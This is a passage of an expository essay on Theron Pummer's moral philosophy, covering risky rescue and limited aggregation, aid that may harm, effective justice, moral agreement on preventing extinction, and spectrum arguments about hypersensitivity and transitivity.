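Muñoz's main objection to the book concerns risk. Suppose you can either give Alan a 99% chance of being saved or run a lottery that picks two people at random from ten billion and gives them a 99% chance of both being saved. Pummer thinks there is more requiring reason to run the lottery, which saves 1.98 lives on average, compared with 0.99 for helping Alan.

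The two options differ greatly in how much they improve each person's chances beforehand. One raises Alan's chance of being saved by 99 percentage points. Under the other, each of the ten billion people has a two in ten billion chance of being picked and then a 99% chance of being saved, or about one in five billion overall, so Alan's gain is five billion times as large as anyone else's.

An ex ante view judges a risky choice by these prospects. On its own, this doesn't favour Alan, because ten billion tiny gains add up to the same 1.98 lives. But under limited aggregation, a one in five billion chance of survival is surely too small to count against Alan's claim. So anyone who accepts both views must help Alan. An ex post view judges the choice by the claims people will have once the result is known. It favours the lottery, because there will then be two lives against one.

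Charities that distribute bednets or vaccines are more like the lottery than like Alan. Suppose a $6,000 donation protects two thousand people and saves two of them. Each gains a one in a thousand chance of being saved, which is far better than one in five billion but may still be too little to count against 99%. Someone who holds both views would have to prefer a charity that saves fewer people but can identify them. Muñoz concludes that Pummer hasn't shown in the book that we have reasons to be effective altruists almost everywhere we turn, since the book contains no argument against holding both views.

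Pummer could avoid the problem by dropping limited aggregation. But he said in the interview that curing billions of headaches rather than saving one life would be the wrong answer, so he would be giving up a view he finds attractive.

He would do better to reject the ex ante view, and there is a good argument for doing so. Suppose a sealed envelope holds the names of the two people the lottery would pick. If you opened it, you would find two people who could each gain a 99% chance, and you would have to help them rather than Alan. You already know this, whatever the names are, so it is odd to side with Alan just because the envelope is shut.

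But ex post views have problems too. If ten billion people drive to the cinema, some of them will almost certainly die on the way. A limited aggregationist who gives those deaths full weight can't let any number of pleasant evenings outweigh them, and so would seem to have to ban the trips.

Pummer thinks that a tiny chance of failure or not knowing who will benefit makes no great difference, as long as you know that your help will probably save lives. He makes an exception for what he calls Risky Diffusion, where you don't know this. The exception doesn't affect most of his case for giving to global health charities, at least for donations large enough that they will probably save someone. It isn't obvious that a $50 donation is large enough.

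### Donations that may do harm

Pulling a stranger out of a pond harms no one, but aid can leave people worse off. In *Risky Giving*, Pummer discusses dangers listed in Leif Wenar's 2010 essay *Poverty Is No Pond*. Aid can strengthen warlords and corrupt officials, draw people away from the work that supports them, raise prices, and delay political reform. These risks are a special problem for non-consequentialists, who think drowning a child is worse than failing to save one.

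Pummer's answer depends on who bears the risk. In Risks to the Ill, a hundred people each have a 20% chance of surviving an illness. A drug in the water supply would raise this to 80%, rather than 90%, because it can also damage the liver. In Risks to the Healthy, a different drug would raise the ill people's chance to 90%, but a hundred healthy people also drink the water, and each would have a 10% chance of dying from the drug.

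Both drugs save a net sixty lives on average, counting the ten healthy people we should expect the second to kill. A consequentialist who cares only about lives saved would have no reason to prefer either. Pummer thinks the second is harder to justify because it exposes some people to danger for the sake of others, while the first balances a risk to each person against a larger benefit to the same person. He borrows the point from Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's *Responding to Global Poverty*.

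Pummer doesn't think it is always wrong to put some people at risk to help others, since almost anything you do creates some risk for someone. But the greater the risk and the harm, the more good the act must be likely to do. It also matters whether the people affected want the risks and benefits taken together, although one person's refusal needn't decide the matter for everyone.

Pummer applied this to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which distributed deworming tablets. People who sleep under the nets get most of the benefit and some of the risk, so their case is like Risks to the Ill. But the dangers Wenar describes extend to everyone else in the region. Pummer replies that less malaria probably helps the whole local economy, so these people also have a chance of benefiting.

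That reply is weaker than the rest. A region can gain on average while some people in it face more danger than benefit, and effects on a whole economy are much harder to establish than effects on the people who sleep under the nets. Pummer accepts that others may disagree about the same data. But he points out that they could still save their money to give later, when we understand the risks better, or pay for research into which charities work.

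The essay also complicates his position on the lottery. The first drug is acceptable because it improves each ill person's prospects beforehand. But it may well turn out that liver damage killed someone who would have survived without treatment, and that person could object that the drug killed them for the benefit of others. So Pummer relies on ex ante prospects to defend risky aid, but needs to resist relying on them when a charity's benefits are thinly spread. He could consistently use one test for imposing harm and another for giving help, but Muñoz notes that Pummer doesn't look for such a hybrid in the book.

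### Whether you must be an effective altruist

In the book, Pummer concludes that many of us must either be effective altruists or give at least as much help over our lives as the minimum required of an effective altruist. So we needn't join a movement or even take up the project of helping others the most, but declining that project doesn't excuse us from helping.

In the *Philosophy Talk* interview, Pummer said that to be an effective altruist you must make the project a significant part of your life, which takes more than a single donation. Someone who gives 10% of their time and money to whatever they think will help others the most counts as an effective altruist, even if they spend the rest on themselves. He didn't claim that morality requires everyone to give exactly that much. Pummer pledged to give a tenth of his own income after coming across the organisation Giving What We Can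 in 2010.

All this assumes that your money is rightfully yours. Your freedom to spend it as you like is one limit on what you must give, and you don't have that freedom over money that belongs to someone else. If much of the wealth in rich countries came from past theft or unfair trade rules, its holders may have to give up far more. They may also owe it to particular people, who may not be the people it would help most.

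### Correcting injustice effectively

In *Effective Justice*, Crisp and Pummer (2020) argue that people who care about justice have the same kind of reason to be effective as effective altruists, whom critics often accuse of neglecting justice. They start from what they take to be the minimal view behind effective altruism, which is that you have a reason to benefit everyone, that you have more reason to benefit them more, and that these reasons sometimes outweigh your others. They then replace benefits with justice, so that you have a reason to promote justice for everyone, and more reason to promote more of it.

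Suppose you have $60,000 to spend on justice in education. You could pay the fees of a fairly poor American student at an elite university, or give the money to Oxfam to build several schools, which would open up education to hundreds of girls in poor countries. Crisp and Pummer think justice gives you more reason to choose the schools. But political action may do more than donating.

Some philosophers will object that justice is something to respect in your own conduct rather than something to increase. Crisp and Pummer reply with cases in which increasing it seems appropriate. In one, you can stop someone from committing either a few small injustices or many large ones. In another, you can stop a country either from discriminating in the promotion of top executives or from denying women any legal right to free speech. It is hard to believe that justice gives you no reason to choose the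 second option in either case. They add that although ten thousand species might be enough, preventing an injustice of a given size matters just as much after you have prevented many others.

The larger difficulty Crisp and Pummer raise is that justice may not be a single thing to promote. A donation might make the distribution of wealth fairer while strengthening an unjust institution. If fair distribution and just institutions are different kinds of justice, there may be no answer to whether the donation promoted justice overall. Crisp and Pummer leave this open. They also describe a puzzle about adding injustices. One act harms child A by 10 to benefit child B by 20, and another harms B by 10 to benefit A by 20. Each act seems unjust by itself, but together they leave both children better off by 10.

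The puzzle also bears on risky aid. A single project may endanger some people to help others, while a hundred such projects in the same region may improve everyone's prospects. Whether a donor may rely on this combined benefit when funding one project depends on whether the other projects will go ahead and whether they will benefit the people that project puts at risk.

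## Preventing human extinction and valuing future lives

Unlike the strangers in Pummer's rescue cases, most of the people who could lose out if humanity died out don't exist yet, and moral theories disagree about whether their never living would be a loss. Pummer argued in a blog post for the Uehiro Centre, *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, that we can set this disagreement aside, because people who hold any minimally plausible moral view should agree that it is very important to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills all intelligent life on Earth.

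### Whether every moral view agrees

Consequentialists who count future people equally have the simplest case for preventing human extinction. Trillions upon trillions of people could live in the future, and if their lives would be good, almost nothing could be worse than losing them. Pummer thinks this arguably holds even if each future person has only 0.001% of the weight of an existing person. At that weight, a trillion future people would count for only ten million existing ones, so the argument works only if the future could hold far more than a trillion people, though a trillion trillion would be more than enough.

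Even on the view that only people who already exist count, there is reason to prevent a nuclear war that would end humanity, because it would kill all of them. Pummer adds that they may have more to lose than we assume, because technology might let many of them live much longer. The argument hardly needs this speculation, since eight billion deaths are bad enough. But it depends on the catastrophe being sudden, because the view that only existing people count gives us much less reason to object if people gradually stop having children.

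Pummer argues that deontologists and virtue ethicists must also have strong reasons to prevent extinction, at least where this doesn't involve much harm to others or damage to their own character. He relies on John Rawls's remark that any ethical doctrine worth our attention takes consequences into account. That isn't enough to show this, because you can care about consequences without thinking that an extra happy life makes an outcome better, or that very small benefits to a great many people together outweigh a life.

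Even egoists, who think each person should maximize their own good, may have strong reasons to prevent extinction. Pummer concedes that this is harder to show if a person's good is only pleasure. But he thinks that kind of egoism is implausible, since it would require you to harm the poor whenever you could do so unseen and would enjoy it slightly more than helping them. A better egoism would count a meaningful life as part of your good, and meaning depends largely on concern for others. He also cites Samuel Scheffler's argument that our lives would lose most of their value if no generations came after us.

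If Scheffler is right, an egoist has a strong reason to want humanity to survive, but not necessarily a strong reason to pay for it. One person's donation changes the chance of extinction very slightly, and the egoist counts only the benefit to their own life, so they would probably benefit more from spending the money on something else.

Finally, Pummer appeals to moral uncertainty. Someone who is 90% sure of hedonistic egoism should still give some weight to other views. Even a 1% chance that future people matter might make preventing extinction the most important thing in the world, because there could be so many of them. But this argument assumes that we can multiply the stakes on a theory by our confidence in it and compare the results across theories. The same method gives weight to theories on which a future containing terrible suffering is worse than no future at all. Pummer says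 in the post that views giving much more weight to suffering than to happiness are "non-crazy" but fairly implausible.

Several readers took him to mean that preventing extinction matters more than anything else. He replied in the comments that he thinks this view is defensible, but that he had only meant to claim that preventing extinction is very important, without saying how important. He had in mind a catastrophe that would quickly wipe out all sentient life on Earth, such as a sufficiently extreme nuclear war or an asteroid impact. He called himself a "sentientist", meaning that he thinks only sentient beings can have well-being in a morally relevant sense. He accepted that wild animals make it harder to say whether the future will be good. He suspected that it is more likely to go extraordinarily well than proportionately badly, but admitted that he didn't have the best evidence for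 this.

### Doubts about the agreement

In his 2020 review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pummer was much less confident about moral agreement than in the blog post, which the review doesn't mention. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, a collapse from which we never recover, or a permanent dystopia. He puts the risk of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Pummer calls the book timely and the best starting place for philosophers who want to work on the subject.

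Ord thinks we should first make humanity safe and leave most of ethics for a "Long Reflection" afterwards. Pummer replies that some philosophy can't wait, because it affects which risks we should reduce and how much reducing them matters. We have little hard evidence about unprecedented events, and a more sceptical approach to estimating their probability might lower Ord's estimate from one in six to one in a thousand. It is also unclear whether we should pursue tiny chances of enormous gains. If preserving humanity's potential is billions of times better than saving a hundred people, perhaps we must choose a one in a billion chance of preserving it over saving the hundred for certain. Many people would be reluctant to do so, but Pummer points out that we can't avoid conclusions of this kind without giving up some plausible-looking principle about how to evaluate risky prospects.

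His ethical doubts mostly concern the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create people whose lives aren't worth living but not good to create people whose lives are. If humanity survives, there will be very many of both, and on this view the happy lives can't make up for the miserable ones. A defender of the asymmetry might then welcome a peaceful extinction, for example through sterilization that everyone had agreed to, and might even think that preventing trillions of miserable lives matters more than saving the billions of people alive today.

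Pummer also suggests that deflecting an asteroid would make us "in a way causally responsible" for the miserable lives that follow, whereas letting it hit would not. A deontologist who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it might therefore object to deflecting the asteroid, or at least think doing so is less important. This is the weaker of his two examples, because other people's choices come between the deflection and most of the later misery, and we don't usually say that a doctor who saves a child has harmed that child's unhappy grandchildren.

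Ord replies that survival keeps our options open. If we survive and later become convinced of the asymmetry, we can still choose extinction, but we can't undo extinction if we turn out to have been wrong. Pummer answers that survival can be irreversible too, since we might become locked into a dystopia. He concludes that a full calculation might still favour avoiding extinction, but perhaps only narrowly.

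Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at one in ten, higher than from any other single source. In the review, Pummer calls this figure alarming. The danger is a system that exceeds human intelligence in every respect and has goals that conflict with human flourishing. Pummer thinks there is wider agreement across moral views about avoiding permanent dystopia than about avoiding extinction, and that dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of the risk from other threats. If so, someone who accepts the asymmetry could still have a strong reason to work on AI risk, though not on asteroid risk.

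Pummer doesn't seem to have written a book or article about AI itself, and his selected publications at the University of St Andrews include none. Apart from these remarks, he mentions AI mainly in lists of problems, as in his encyclopedia entry with MacAskill.

### From excellent lives to lives barely worth living

If extra happy lives do make the world better, a different problem arises. Imagine ten billion people with excellent lives, scored at 100. Twenty billion people at 99 would seem better, and forty billion at about 98 better still. Each step lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% and doubles the population. After 69 steps, quality of life has halved. After 459, it is just under 1, which we can treat as barely worth living, and the number of people has 149 digits.

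If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the last population is better than the first. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument doesn't depend on doubling the population, because anyone who thinks that twice as many people isn't enough to make up for a 1% drop can choose a larger number.

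Arguments that move by small steps like this are called spectrum arguments. In *Sorites on What Matters* (2022), Pummer argues that rejecting one of the steps has an implication that is very hard to accept. Suppose you think that no number of people at 49.5 would be better than ten billion people at 50. If more good lives are better, a trillion trillion people at 50 would be vastly better than ten billion at 50. But if we lowered all of the trillion trillion to 49.5, the outcome would no longer be better than ten billion people at 50. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity, where a slight difference in the facts makes a radical difference in value. He compares it to deserving hell rather than heaven for uttering one more mild obscenity.

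One objection is that half a point each for a trillion trillion people isn't a slight difference. Pummer accepts this and responds by changing one life at a time. He starts with the ten billion people at 50, lowers one of them to 49.5, and adds enough new people at 49.5 to make up for it. He repeats this until nobody is left at 50. If the result is no better than the original population, there must have been a step where no number of extra people could make up for one person losing half a point, which is still hypersensitivity, but now to a difference that really is slight.

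This assumes that a vastly larger population at the same quality of life is vastly better. Someone could reject that assumption if they think extra lives add less and less value once there are enough people, and Pummer admits that it is controversial. But he thinks it is hard to deny that vastly more people suffering would be vastly worse. A parallel argument then implies that enough lives just below the level worth living would be worse than ten billion lives of terrible suffering.

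### Keeping "better than" transitive

Larry Temkin thinks spectrum arguments give us strong reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive. In his best-known example, a slightly milder pain is worse than a stronger one if it lasts much longer. Repeating this step with milder and milder pains leads to the conclusion that some number of years with a sore hangnail would be worse than two years of torture. Temkin thinks we have strong reason to accept each step and to reject the conclusion. We could do both if "better than" weren't transitive.

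Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, replies that giving up transitivity wouldn't solve the problem. He reconstructs the argument so that we compare every pain with the same two years of torture:

1. Three years of torture are worse than two.
2. If some length of one pain is worse than two years of torture, then some greater length of a slightly milder pain is too.
3. So, after enough steps, some number of years with a sore hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

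This version doesn't use transitivity. It needs the second claim, but Pummer thinks anyone who accepts Temkin's steps should accept that claim too. If extra length can make up for slightly less intensity when we compare two neighbouring pains, it should also do so when we compare each of them with the torture. So Temkin's claims create a problem even without transitivity, and the original argument gives us at most a weak reason to reject transitivity.

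Temkin could reply that the factors relevant to comparing two things may depend on what those things are. How long a pain lasts might matter a great deal when comparing pains of similar intensity, and much less when comparing a hangnail with torture. Pummer answers that even if this is plausible, transitivity and his linking claim both remain plausible too. That seems true, but the linking claim would be much less convincing to someone who already accepts Temkin's view. Pummer could more modestly claim that even some support for the linking claim makes the case against transitivity weaker than it looked.

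### Why it isn't only a puzzle about vague words

Many philosophers think spectrum arguments resemble the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, so it seems that a single grain must be a heap. Something is wrong with that argument, but few people think they need to revise their beliefs about what counts as a heap.

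Pummer thinks this comparison is misleading for two reasons. First, when we can't say whether some sand is a heap, we know everything about the sand and are only choosing how to describe it, but whether one population is better than another isn't just a choice of words. Second, adding sand to a fairly flat pile hardly makes it "heapier", so if adding sand to a slightly flatter pile can't make it heapier at all, the tiny difference in shape hasn't made a great difference in heapiness. Pummer assumes, however, that adding good lives makes a population much better.

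We could say instead that it is indeterminate which step fails. This makes the cutoff less arbitrary, but Pummer thinks it doesn't make hypersensitivity any more believable. If someone told you that out of a hundred exactly similar worlds, ninety-nine are very good and one isn't good at all, adding that it is indeterminate which one wouldn't make the claim more believable.

Other philosophers have more hope for solutions of this sort. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, discuss two ways to keep transitivity. One appeals to vagueness, and the other to the possibility that some outcomes are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Pummer considered the second idea in the 2017 paper and thought it only slightly less implausible than saying that a tiny difference in pain can outweigh any difference in length, because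 the tiny difference could still prevent the longer pain from being worse, however long it lasts.

### Pain, knowledge and friendship in a single life

In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) applies the same idea to how well a single life goes, rather than to populations. The paper challenges pluralism, the view that several different things are good for us in themselves, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Hedonists, by contrast, think that only pleasure is good for us in itself, and only pain is bad.

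Pummer suggests that there is a limit to how good a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain can be, however much knowledge and friendship it contains. Hedonists can easily explain this. Pluralists could say that the limit applies only above a certain amount of pain. But then two lives that differ only slightly in pain could differ enormously in well-being, if both contained enough knowledge and friendship.

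They could instead put a limit on how much these other goods can ever contribute. Pummer illustrates the difficulty with four painless lives that contain equal pleasure:

| Units of other goods | Contribution to well-being |
|---|---|
| 5 | 300 |
| 200 | 999 |
| 500 | 999.99 |
| 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

Going from 5 units to 200 adds 699 points, while going from 500 to twenty million adds less than a hundredth of a point. Pummer finds it implausible that such a large increase could matter so little. Many pluralists will find this easier to accept, since the idea that more of a good thing eventually adds less is familiar. Pummer presents his argument as support for hedonism, but it can at least as naturally be read as a list of each view's drawbacks.

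### The next book

In his 2023 interview with the Blog of the APA, Pummer said that his next book, *Hypersensitive Ethics*, would argue that hypersensitivity doesn't exist. He concluded that for any amount of intense pain, some amount of mild pain is worse, a conclusion Temkin resists.

Pummer also thought the argument might rule out the procreation asymmetry. Plenty of happiness in a life can outweigh some suffering in it, but the asymmetry implies that if the same suffering made up the whole of a separate life, no amount of happiness in other lives could outweigh it. Pummer considers Parfit's view that a person's identity over time consists in physical and psychological connections, which come in degrees. If that view is right, the difference between one life and two can be slight, and it shouldn't make an extreme difference to value. Ruling out the asymmetry would remove one of Pummer's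 main doubts about moral agreement on extinction, but only for readers who accept both Parfit's view of identity and the rejection of hypersensitivity.

Rejecting hypersensitivity also makes limited aggregation harder to defend, since that view ignores harms that are too small compared with a larger one. If a harm just above the cutoff counts and one just below it doesn't, a tiny difference in severity decides whether a billion people's claims matter at all. Pummer could say that enough mild pain is worse than agony but that we should still prevent the agony, because what we ought to do doesn't depend only on which outcome is better. He would then have to explain why a tiny difference in harm can sharply change what we have reason to do, but not how good or bad an outcome is.

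### Tiny chances for a hundred million people

Limited aggregation also makes it harder to justify spending money on preventing extinction. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research for a country of a hundred million people, who face a one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all. The research would halve that risk, saving fifty lives on average, forty more than the treatment.

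Judged ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, the research raises everyone's chance of survival by only one in two million. Curran thinks this is too little to count against a patient's near-certain death. On her test, a smaller burden counts against a larger one only if you may let someone else suffer the larger one to avoid bearing the smaller one yourself. If a child is choking across the road, you must cross to help, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill you. So a tiny risk of death doesn't count against a likely death, and Arthur must treat the patients.

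Judging by results instead, as ex post views do, would help if each person faced a separate risk, because about fifty people would then actually be saved. But in Arthur's case either everyone dies or nobody does, and the research will almost certainly make no difference. Curran therefore discounts each of the hundred million claims almost to nothing before asking whether they count.

This is a serious problem for the solution that seemed to work for Pummer's lottery. In the lottery, a sealed envelope would certainly have held the names of two people you could save, but an envelope listing the people saved by Arthur's research would almost certainly be empty.

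One could first ask whether the claims are large enough to count, and only then discount them for improbability. On this approach, a hundred million deaths would count. But Curran points out that it would also forbid a new flight path that saves many travellers time, because the path creates a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the one inhabitant of an island. She also considers the objection that some existential risks are much higher than one in a million. She answers that what matters is how much we can reduce a risk, and that we can rarely change the distant future with much confidence. There are exceptions, such as leaving money in trust.

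Her argument seems strongest against small donations. If a government could reduce the risk of catastrophe by a whole percentage point, each person's chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. You may well not be required to accept a 1% risk of death to save a stranger, so each person's claim to that reduction might be large enough to count. But the claims would then support the government's programme without supporting the many small contributions that pay for it, which is awkward.

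Curran still finds it plausible that a moral theory should at least permit us to reduce catastrophic risks, and that we shouldn't let a man die to spare any number of train passengers a delay. She suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently accommodate both claims. Someone who accepts limited aggregation therefore needs another reason to prevent extinction, or a way to give small chances moral weight, before joining Pummer's moral agreement on saving the world.

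Acting on a small chance is easier to defend when the competing claims are weak. In *Vagueness and Making a Difference*, one of *Theron Pummer's Posts* for the Uehiro Centre's blog, he discusses buying factory-farmed chicken. Your purchase will probably change nothing, but it has a small chance of leading farmers to raise many more birds. Pummer thinks the expected harm is significant and arguably enough to make the purchase wrong. Limited aggregation needn't block this conclusion, because the competing claim is only to the pleasure of a meal, whereas Arthur's research competes with saving ten people's lives.
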